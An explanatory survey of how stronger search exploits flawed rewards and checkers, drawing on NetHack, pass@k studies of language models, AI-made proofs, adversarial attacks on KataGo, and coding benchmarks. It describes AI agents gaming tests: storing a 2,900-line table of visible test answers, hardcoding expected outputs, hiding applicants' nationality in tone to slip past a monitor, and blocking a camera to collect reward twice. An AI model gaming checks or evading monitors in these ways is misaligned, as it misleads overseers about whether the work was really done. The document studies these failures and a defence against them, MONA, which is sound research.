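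Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to play the dungeon game NetHack, using a reward learned from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which earlier methods had often failed to do. The program succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like a randomly chosen character, and waited for one to look like the Oracle. This worked because the check for success used only what was on the screen. Earlier programs had not found this trick, and Klissarov and colleagues speculated that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly, though they did not test this by varying the amount of exploration. If they are right, the lack of exploits by earlier programs was not evidence that the check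 was sound.

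## Language models: more sampling, more training and new proofs

A language model's prior comes almost entirely from people, unlike that of most evolutionary searches, which start from random genomes. Developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. The resulting *base model* assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If the text is a geometry problem, the likely continuations resemble what people write when they solve one.

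One way to search with a language model is to draw many answers from it and keep one that passes a check. The other is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the ones that passed. Since 2025 researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning lets a model find solutions its base model would practically never produce, or only makes it produce good ones more often.

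### The chance that one of k answers is right

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Pass@k* is the average of this chance over a set of problems.

Suppose the base model solves the easier of two problems 10% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

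| Samples (k) | Base: easier | Base: harder | Base: average | Trained: easier | Trained: harder | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 60% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 37% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 82% |

The trained model is over five times better with one sample, but the base model overtakes it at 19 samples. The trained model already solves the easier problem, so extra samples can't help it much there, and it has become worse at the harder one. With enough samples, any model that gives the right answer some probability would approach 100%, and so would a program that typed random letters. Pass@k at a few hundred samples therefore shows which problems a model can solve with a realistic amount of sampling.

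### Trained models against their base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of problems, from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images. They typically drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

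With one sample per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and usually overtook them. On the Minerva science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. On the 2024 AIME, models from two other training projects started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still lost the lead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

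Yue and colleagues also tested one model as its training progressed. The table shows its results on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on, and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 easier problems.

| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 sample | Competition problems, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
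| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt at the competition problems, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by five points. This fall is small, and it did not occur in every comparison. After 150 steps the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods on the competition problems, three ended between 0.1 and 0.6 points above the base model at 256 samples. These figures better support the claim that training added almost nothing to the range of problems the model could solve than the claim that training always shrinks that range.

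Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the model could sometimes answer without working through them, and saw a similar pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest questions and found that the base model had produced at least one sound argument for five of six, and the trained model for four of six.

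Their reading may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reasoning concerns a town of 900 people and four kinds of possessions. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805, also 100 too low. The errors cancel when it subtracts the second total from the first, and the final answer of 73 is right. Programming tests are harder to pass by accident, and the base models caught up on those too.

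### Why training might stay close to the prior

GRPO, the most common training method in these experiments, has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight when they trained models themselves. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of such groups would contain a right answer. Training therefore mostly strengthens solutions that were already fairly common. With groups of 32, the figure would be about 3%. When Yue and colleagues used groups of that size, the trained model did better at 128 samples, though the base model still overtook it.

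AlphaGo Zero faced a similar problem with moves to which its prior gave little probability, and its developers solved it by adding noise to the prior. This is harder with language, because random words almost never produce a valid solution, whereas random Go moves still produce a game that somebody wins and the system can learn from. Yue and colleagues suggest that this keeps training near the base model's habits. In contrast, they found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems it could solve. The resulting model beat its base model at every number of samples because it had acquired a better prior.

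Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable each word of a text is under a model, on average. Under the base model, the trained model's answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones. That test used 16 answers from each model to each of two problems, so it could easily have missed something unusual. The benchmarks are also a poor place to look for novelty, since the people who wrote the problems knew how to solve them.

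The training runs were short, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer ones would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Work on prolonged training, such as ProRL, argues that they can. Repeated selection gives some reason to expect this. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 gets little reinforcement at first, but training on easier problems can make its individual steps more common, so later rounds are more likely to produce it.

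### Searching for more probable answers

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) showed that sampling differently from a base model can provide much of the benefit of further training. The method favours answers that are already probable under the model by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescaling. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

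Applying the power to the whole answer gives a different result from applying it to one word at a time. For example, if answers have two words, the base model might give "A B" a probability of 0.4 and "B A" and "B B" 0.3 each. The first word is more likely to be B, and sharpening only that choice with a power of four makes it B 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers instead produces "A B" 61% of the time, because it is the most probable complete answer. The method therefore involves a kind of lookahead, since a step that looks good now may lead only to weak continuations.

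Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It compares the two versions' probabilities and keeps one at random, with odds that favour the more probable one. It repeats the rewriting and comparison many times before extending the text.

In tests on three small models, the method nearly matched a GRPO-trained model on MATH500 and beat it on a programming benchmark, a subject outside that model's training. It uses no checker and no examples. It improves answers by favoring outputs that are more probable under the base model, so here stronger search came with less novelty. This works because a small model's mistakes are often improbable slips in otherwise standard reasoning.

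### The Unique Games proof

Nobody can run the same comparison on the 2026 proofs. They came from much larger systems, several of them unreleased, and they settle questions that people had failed to answer for years. The only evidence about their novelty is the judgment of specialists.

The *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns colouring the points of a network. Each link between two points carries a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point forces the colours of all the points connected to it, and each starting colour can be tried in turn. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules is NP-hard when 99% of them can be obeyed at once, meaning that no efficient method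 exists unless P = NP. If it is true, then for many practical optimisation problems it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods.

OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026 with a computer-checked version in Lean. The next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

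A code here is a long way of writing down a colour, so that someone can catch a false claim by checking a few symbols. The standard *long code* lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour, such as "is it red or blue?". For ten colours that takes 1,024 answers. A noise test picks two nearly identical questions and checks whether the answers agree. Moshkovitz did not recognise the long code or its well-known shorter relative in OpenAI's proof, and she described the new code as a recursive construction.

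This is the clearest expert judgement that an AI-made proof of 2026 contains a new idea, though it was a first reaction. When Moshkovitz wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of OpenAI's proofs, and she complained that nobody could read this one without the help of AI. She also thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code, based on half-spaces. If so, the proof is strange partly because of the route the search happened to take. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's 4-by-4 method used complex numbers that a change of coordinates removed.

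People were inventing codes for related problems at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) and Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) report that Dor Minzer of MIT and two of his students had already finished proving a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, when rumours about OpenAI reached him on 11 September. They posted a 95-page paper three days later. Huxiu reports that their proof also relies on a new error-correcting code. Their result implies that even if a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, finding such a colouring is still NP-hard when any fixed number of extra colours is allowed. OpenAI's result is stronger, but using a new code does not by itself show that a proof went beyond what human researchers were doing that summer.

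### Known tools, distant fields and false beliefs

Experts have described several other proofs as new combinations of known ideas. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the counterexample innovative for using ideas from a distant field. People improved on it substantially within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-made proof had come close to this one's standard.

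In *How AI solved an open math problem*, Hulick quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who thinks that the models' strength lies in "combining existing things". Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester told her that AI is most useful when it explores a thousand dead ends to find a connection that people missed. This kind of search depends heavily on the model's prior. A model trained on every branch of mathematics can give a small but usable probability to a tool from a distant branch, which a specialist who has never heard of the tool would not consider. Any one person is therefore unlikely to find the combination, even though each part has been published.

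Human priors can also be wrong. Quanta Magazine describes an AI-found object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. The new proof shows the paper was wrong, and the magazine suggests that the paper's claim was one reason mathematicians had struggled to find the object. A false belief like this leaves a lot to discover where experts have stopped looking, so a search there can find something surprising with fairly ordinary methods.

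Several of the OpenAI results that Aaronson lists show that a surprising answer is separate from a surprising method. One is that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which nobody had seriously doubted, although a whole community of researchers had worked on proving it. Another solves a problem about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most researchers expected. He does not comment on how new the method is for either result, but he notes that OpenAI reached the exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication by an entirely different route from the one used for the earlier records.

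In August, Noam Brown, who built Libratus and now works at OpenAI, said that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. He also said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. In September the company announced a proof about the behaviour of fluids that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Unique Games proof followed in October. Failure on a problem in August was therefore weak evidence that it would stay unsolved over the next few months. The proofs don't bear on Brown's point about new branches and new conjectures, because they settle existing conjectures.

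### Elliptic curve records

The record for the rank of an elliptic curve shows what a well-known method can do with more search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. Some of its points have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions, and you can use two of these to find a third. For example, the line through (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets this curve again at (4, 9). You can reach every other such point on the curve from those two by drawing more lines, using tangents and switching the sign of y. One starting point would not be enough, so the curve has *rank* 2.

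To prove that a curve has rank at least 32, you list 32 points and show by a calculation that none of them can be obtained from the others. The evaluator is therefore exact, and the hard part is finding the curve.

Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. In 2019, according to Quanta Magazine, Zev Klagsbrun offered him computing power and fast code and persuaded him to resume the search. The two raised the record to 29 in 2024. On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits both to an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. By 17 October, Elkies and Klagsbrun, now with Samuel Li, had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a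 social network for mathematicians. Dujella (2026), in *Rank ≥ 32*, lists 32 points on the curve.

AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from 29 to 32 with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The technique starts from a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and searches it for exceptional ones. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. The new curves had not been recorded before, and the speed surprised people, but the strategy was not new, and Elkies was soon ahead again. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so the room left for improvement might be small or infinite.

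### How much search the proofs took

Public accounts of these proofs give dates, and sometimes the number of people involved, but rarely the number of attempts or the computing time. Without those figures it is hard to compare models, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) rises with k. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of proving it within 100 attempts and about a 63% chance within 1,000. A company that ran ten times as many attempts with the same model would therefore seem to have a far more capable one.

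Failures are also missing from the record. OpenAI's October release contained 377 claimed proofs in 722 papers, but a reader cannot tell whether the model had tried 400 problems or 40,000. The systems also changed from month to month, so more training, longer attempts and better priors all arrived together. The 2026 results show that AI systems can prove harder theorems than they could a year earlier, but not that their methods became more unusual, since the proof with an entirely new code and the records set with a 2006 technique appeared within weeks of each other. Settling that question would require running a fixed model on a fixed list of open problems at several levels of search, and having specialists judge how unusual the methods in the resulting proofs were.

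### Proofs that people have not read

Because a computer checks every step of a formal proof, the result can be confirmed even if the argument is very long or unfamiliar. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that in November Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

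This makes Lean a much stricter evaluator than those in the pass@k experiments. A program that compares only the final number accepted the solution in which two errors of 100 cancelled, but Lean would have rejected it at the first wrong sum. Mistakes got through in OpenAI's papers that had no formal version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company soon withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. About 42% of the papers had Lean versions at that point.

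Strict checking doesn't reward clarity, so a search guided by a proof checker isn't steered toward arguments that people can learn from. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, an expert on tilings, found some new ideas in OpenAI's paper on a three-dimensional shape that fills space without a repeating pattern, but thought it was needlessly hard to follow. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton could not find a specific flaw in several papers on black holes because they were too vague to judge.

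The checker also confirms only the statement written in Lean. Johan Commelin, director of the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main mathematics library, told Quanta Magazine that a human expert must check that this statement matches the theorem. He added that some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, though he had not checked this himself.

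## When search goes beyond what the reward or the training covered

A proof checker is as reliable on a bizarre argument as on a familiar one, but most evaluators are less reliable on unfamiliar cases. A system's own competence can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as when Thompson's evolved tone detector became unreliable outside the temperatures at which it had evolved. Sims's swimming creatures illustrate a failure of the evaluator, because they gained speed from errors in the simulator and their high scores were therefore wrong. More search can partly make up for missing competence, but it cannot correct a wrong score and may find more ways to exploit it.

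### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent started from random play and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo. It used Monte Carlo tree search, with KataGo's own network predicting KataGo's replies. It first faced an old version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search simulations.

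A game of Go ends when both players pass. In the first exploit, the opponent got KataGo, playing without lookahead, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The opponent then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new opponent found a weakness that has been much harder to fix.

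This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring and wins the game. A human player would see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
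| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 simulations is much stronger than the best human players. The opponent that beat it used only 600, and giving it more did not help. The opponent loses to amateurs, so its wins come from one specific weakness in KataGo.

Extra lookahead made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games even with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Lookahead probably helps so slowly because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, it will do so in thousands of slightly different positions, and the search finds the mistake only along lines that come close to the capture.

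People can use the strategy too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other players have since beaten several more programs this way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

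### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions in which the ring attack was under way, at first in 0.08% of its games against itself. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo running just 32 simulations. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it used a variation of the ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

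Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others, each time by training new attackers.

| Defence | Defended program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, against a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
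| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

A different kind of attack used a rule that forbids recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gave away two stones, and the rule then stopped it from taking one back, which revived a dead group of the attacker's stones. KataGo had trained with this version of the rule and received it as an input, but it blundered anyway. Finding the mistake required looking only a few moves ahead, and more lookahead made this attack less effective.

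In the nine-round defence, a program and its attacker took turns training, each until it could beat the other. The program learned to beat every attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games, but new attackers could still beat it. One won 81% of games at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the program, but it stopped winning when the program searched more deeply.

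The last defence tested whether the network's architecture was the cause. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe that doesn't account for the group forming a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a top-level program with a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can directly influence every other, but it also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect self-play, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

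David Wu, KataGo's main developer, gives a compatible explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players judge whether an eye is real by counting the opponent's stones on the four points diagonal to it. Two or more usually make the eye false. This rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so Wu thinks the network misjudges them by applying rules that work for ordinary groups. People often make the same mistake at first, but they learn the exception from a few examples.

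In the same interview, which Go Magic adapted from a podcast, Wu said that after training on many more ring positions, KataGo judges the vast majority correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of ring size, eyes and surrounding groups to cover with examples.

These results show that a program can be far better than any human on average without having learned a concept that amateurs find easy. They do not show that stronger search drives KataGo into positions it cannot handle, because the attacker's search led the games there. Someone who plays normally will rarely meet the problem.

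### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the other kind of failure by deliberately writing flawed rewards. They used four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward and one or more *proxy* rewards that resembled it, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on a proxy and measured the true reward.

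In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy rewards a high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine continue at 30 and the average, counting the stopped car as zero, is 27. Over three kilometres, stopping saves the nine drivers 20 seconds each, but the tenth never completes the journey.

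Agents with small neural networks learned to merge. Above a certain network size, agents parked the car on the ramp instead, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of those it fell abruptly.

They also varied three other kinds of strength:

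- Longer training on a Riverraid proxy that underpenalised jerky movement improved both rewards at first, and then the true reward fell.
- Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one.
- More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues chose the flaws in the rewards, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards go wrong in practice. It is also debatable whether the larger network did anything bad in two of the five cases. In the epidemic task, it imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward was lower because the true reward also counted political cost, which the proxy ignored. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the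 true reward was the expected cost.

The traffic result is more worrying, and the obvious check of comparing the proxy and true rewards on ordinary behaviour would not always have caught problems like it. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so the proxy would have looked reasonable to a designer.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by measuring how far their choices were from those of a smaller agent that people had checked. One such detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time on one traffic task, but only 45% of the time on the epidemic task, slightly worse than guessing. Distance from familiar behaviour is therefore an unreliable sign that an agent is bad.

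### Coding models and the tests they can see

Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict Pan and colleagues. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), AI coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests used the same features in combination but required nothing beyond the written specification. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

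Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Longer programs had larger gaps, and among the worst tenth of runs, the gap increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

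Most of these gaps came from programming mistakes rather than deliberate exploits. In a typical case, an agent building a database wrote separate code for each type of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces did not work together. Better programmers make fewer such mistakes, so much of the improvement with capability comes from better programming.

Zhao and colleagues also varied search while keeping the tests the same. They used three methods in which an agent was repeatedly asked to improve its program, and more rounds did not reliably reduce the gap. In one run, an agent first wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later the agent ran an existing compiler to get the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table, which recognised each test program and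 returned its answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9 but increased the gap for the compiler by 25.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models hard programming problems and test files that the models could read and edit. They found no significant trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may be moving to harder tasks, since their problems stayed the same while the models improved.

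Two other results support that suspicion. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of five models in text-based games, cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. In *EvilGenie*, nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program for four of those nine and for one of the other 145.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the instructions, for example by demanding the answer 3 where the correct answer was 2. They told models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 did so on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks. This may be partly because some of the cheating takes skill. One trick was to count how often a test had called a function, so that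 the function could return different outputs for the same input. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### When stronger systems exploit the reward more

The results are easier to reconcile if one asks whether the intended behaviour can earn the highest score. In *SpecBench* it can, because every task has a reference program that passes all the tests. A model that can write such a program gains nothing by cheating. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, parking the car scored higher than merging, so a better optimiser was more likely to find that strategy. In *ImpossibleBench*, a model could score only by cheating.

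| Experiment | Could the intended behaviour earn the top score? | What happened with stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, the five proxies that went wrong | No | True reward fell |
| *SpecBench* | Yes | Smaller gap between visible and hidden tests |
| *EvilGenie*, problems with sound tests | Yes | No overall trend over time; less cheating among more capable Anthropic models |
| *ImpossibleBench* | No | Generally more cheating |

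On this account, a model may cheat less on every fixed test as it improves and still cheat whenever a task is too hard for it. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, but people also give it harder ones.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in what they varied. Pan and colleagues changed one property of an agent at a time, whereas the coding studies compared finished products, which differ in size, training and the developer's efforts to discourage cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of exploitation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the two Claude models were also good at the tasks.

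The most relevant comparison for search power is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tests 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, which had much more training by trial and error, did so over 20 times as often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such measurements, calls this comparison suggestive but draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models. None of these studies covers the models released since June 2026.

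### Strategies that nobody can check

In *MONA*, the Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) draw a safety argument from AlphaGo's move 37. Following a move that experts could not understand was safe because the reward in Go is exact, so a strategy that wins is a good strategy. Elsewhere the reward may be wrong, so a strategy that people don't understand may be brilliant, or it may have reached unfamiliar conditions where the reward is mistaken. People cannot reliably notice this or tell which of the two has happened. Farquhar and colleagues picture a spotlight on the strategies that experts understand, and write that "AlphaGo shows that RL [reinforcement learning] agents will not stay in the spotlight".

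Developers usually deal with reward hacking by patching the reward once they notice bad behaviour. That fails when they don't notice. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is instead meant to keep an agent from learning such strategies. It works as follows:

1. Divide the task into steps short enough for an overseer to judge.
2. Let the agent take a step.
3. Have the overseer score the step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens afterwards.
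4. Train the agent to improve that step's score, ignoring all later rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces step 4 with the current reward plus all expected future rewards, so it can reinforce an early action that nobody would approve of if that action leads to a high reward later. Under MONA, the agent learns to plan ahead only through the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, another model or a research team.

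Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also shaped how the model wrote them, and it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the task is to say whether a number is prime, the tests might include only 4, 6, 8 and 9, so a program that always answers "no" would pass them all.

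With MONA, the model had nothing to gain from easy tests. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA led to a lower measured reward than ordinary training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores. The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. Otherwise it was too good at the problems for training to have much effect.

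In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one. The model trained with MONA did not do this and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

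The hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and rewarding the summary according to the outcome. The method works only if the overseer's judgement is independent of the outcome.

They also varied how far ahead an agent planned in a small grid world where it had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. Agents that optimised over only a few steps behaved as intended. Agents with a longer horizon put a block in front of the camera and collected the reward twice. When the overseer's approval was unreliable, a very short horizon was not enough to complete the task, so an intermediate horizon worked best.

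MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written the expected answers into its program. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA reduces performance, because the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate. They think move 37 would have been "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. They do not recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

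The overseer only has to recognise a good step, not invent it, so an agent trained this way could still outperform people. How much performance it would lose is unknown, because these experiments all used flawed rewards, where following the reward more closely made things worse. Judging by Move 37 may overstate the loss, since KataGo rates more ordinary moves about equally. Libratus's overbets are a better example of what could be lost, since an expert overseer would probably have marked them down.

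### New options and the case for testing first

Yudkowsky makes a related argument that a system's good behaviour in testing can be weak evidence about what it will do when it becomes more capable. A system that always chooses the option that scores highest by its own standards may behave well in testing because the best of its limited options is harmless. When it becomes more capable, it has more options, and one of the new ones may score highest. This is the larger-set argument from the Scrabble example, applied to safety. A customer-service program scored on satisfaction ratings may start by giving helpful answers and later, with access to the company's systems, raise its score by sending the survey only to happy customers.

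The traffic experiment is a small example of this. Every agent could have stopped the car, but only the larger networks learned that doing so increased the reward, so tests on the smaller ones would not have revealed the problem. The hide-and-seek bug was similar. But the argument shows only that new abilities can undo good behaviour. They also make new honest solutions possible, which is probably why stronger models did better in *SpecBench*.

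KataGo was over 99% confident in positions it had badly misjudged, so a rule to be careful when unsure would have made no difference. This counts against the reply that a sufficiently capable system would recognise unfamiliar conditions and test its ideas cautiously before relying on them, as an engineer builds a prototype. Human experts keep a safety margin, which protects them against this kind of undetected error, but the poker and Diplomacy programs played without one.

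However, KataGo is an imperfect test of the reply. It cannot learn during a game or run an experiment, and it can check a plan only by lookahead, which uses the same faulty network. More lookahead did help it somewhat. A system that could try things out and learn from the results might do much better.

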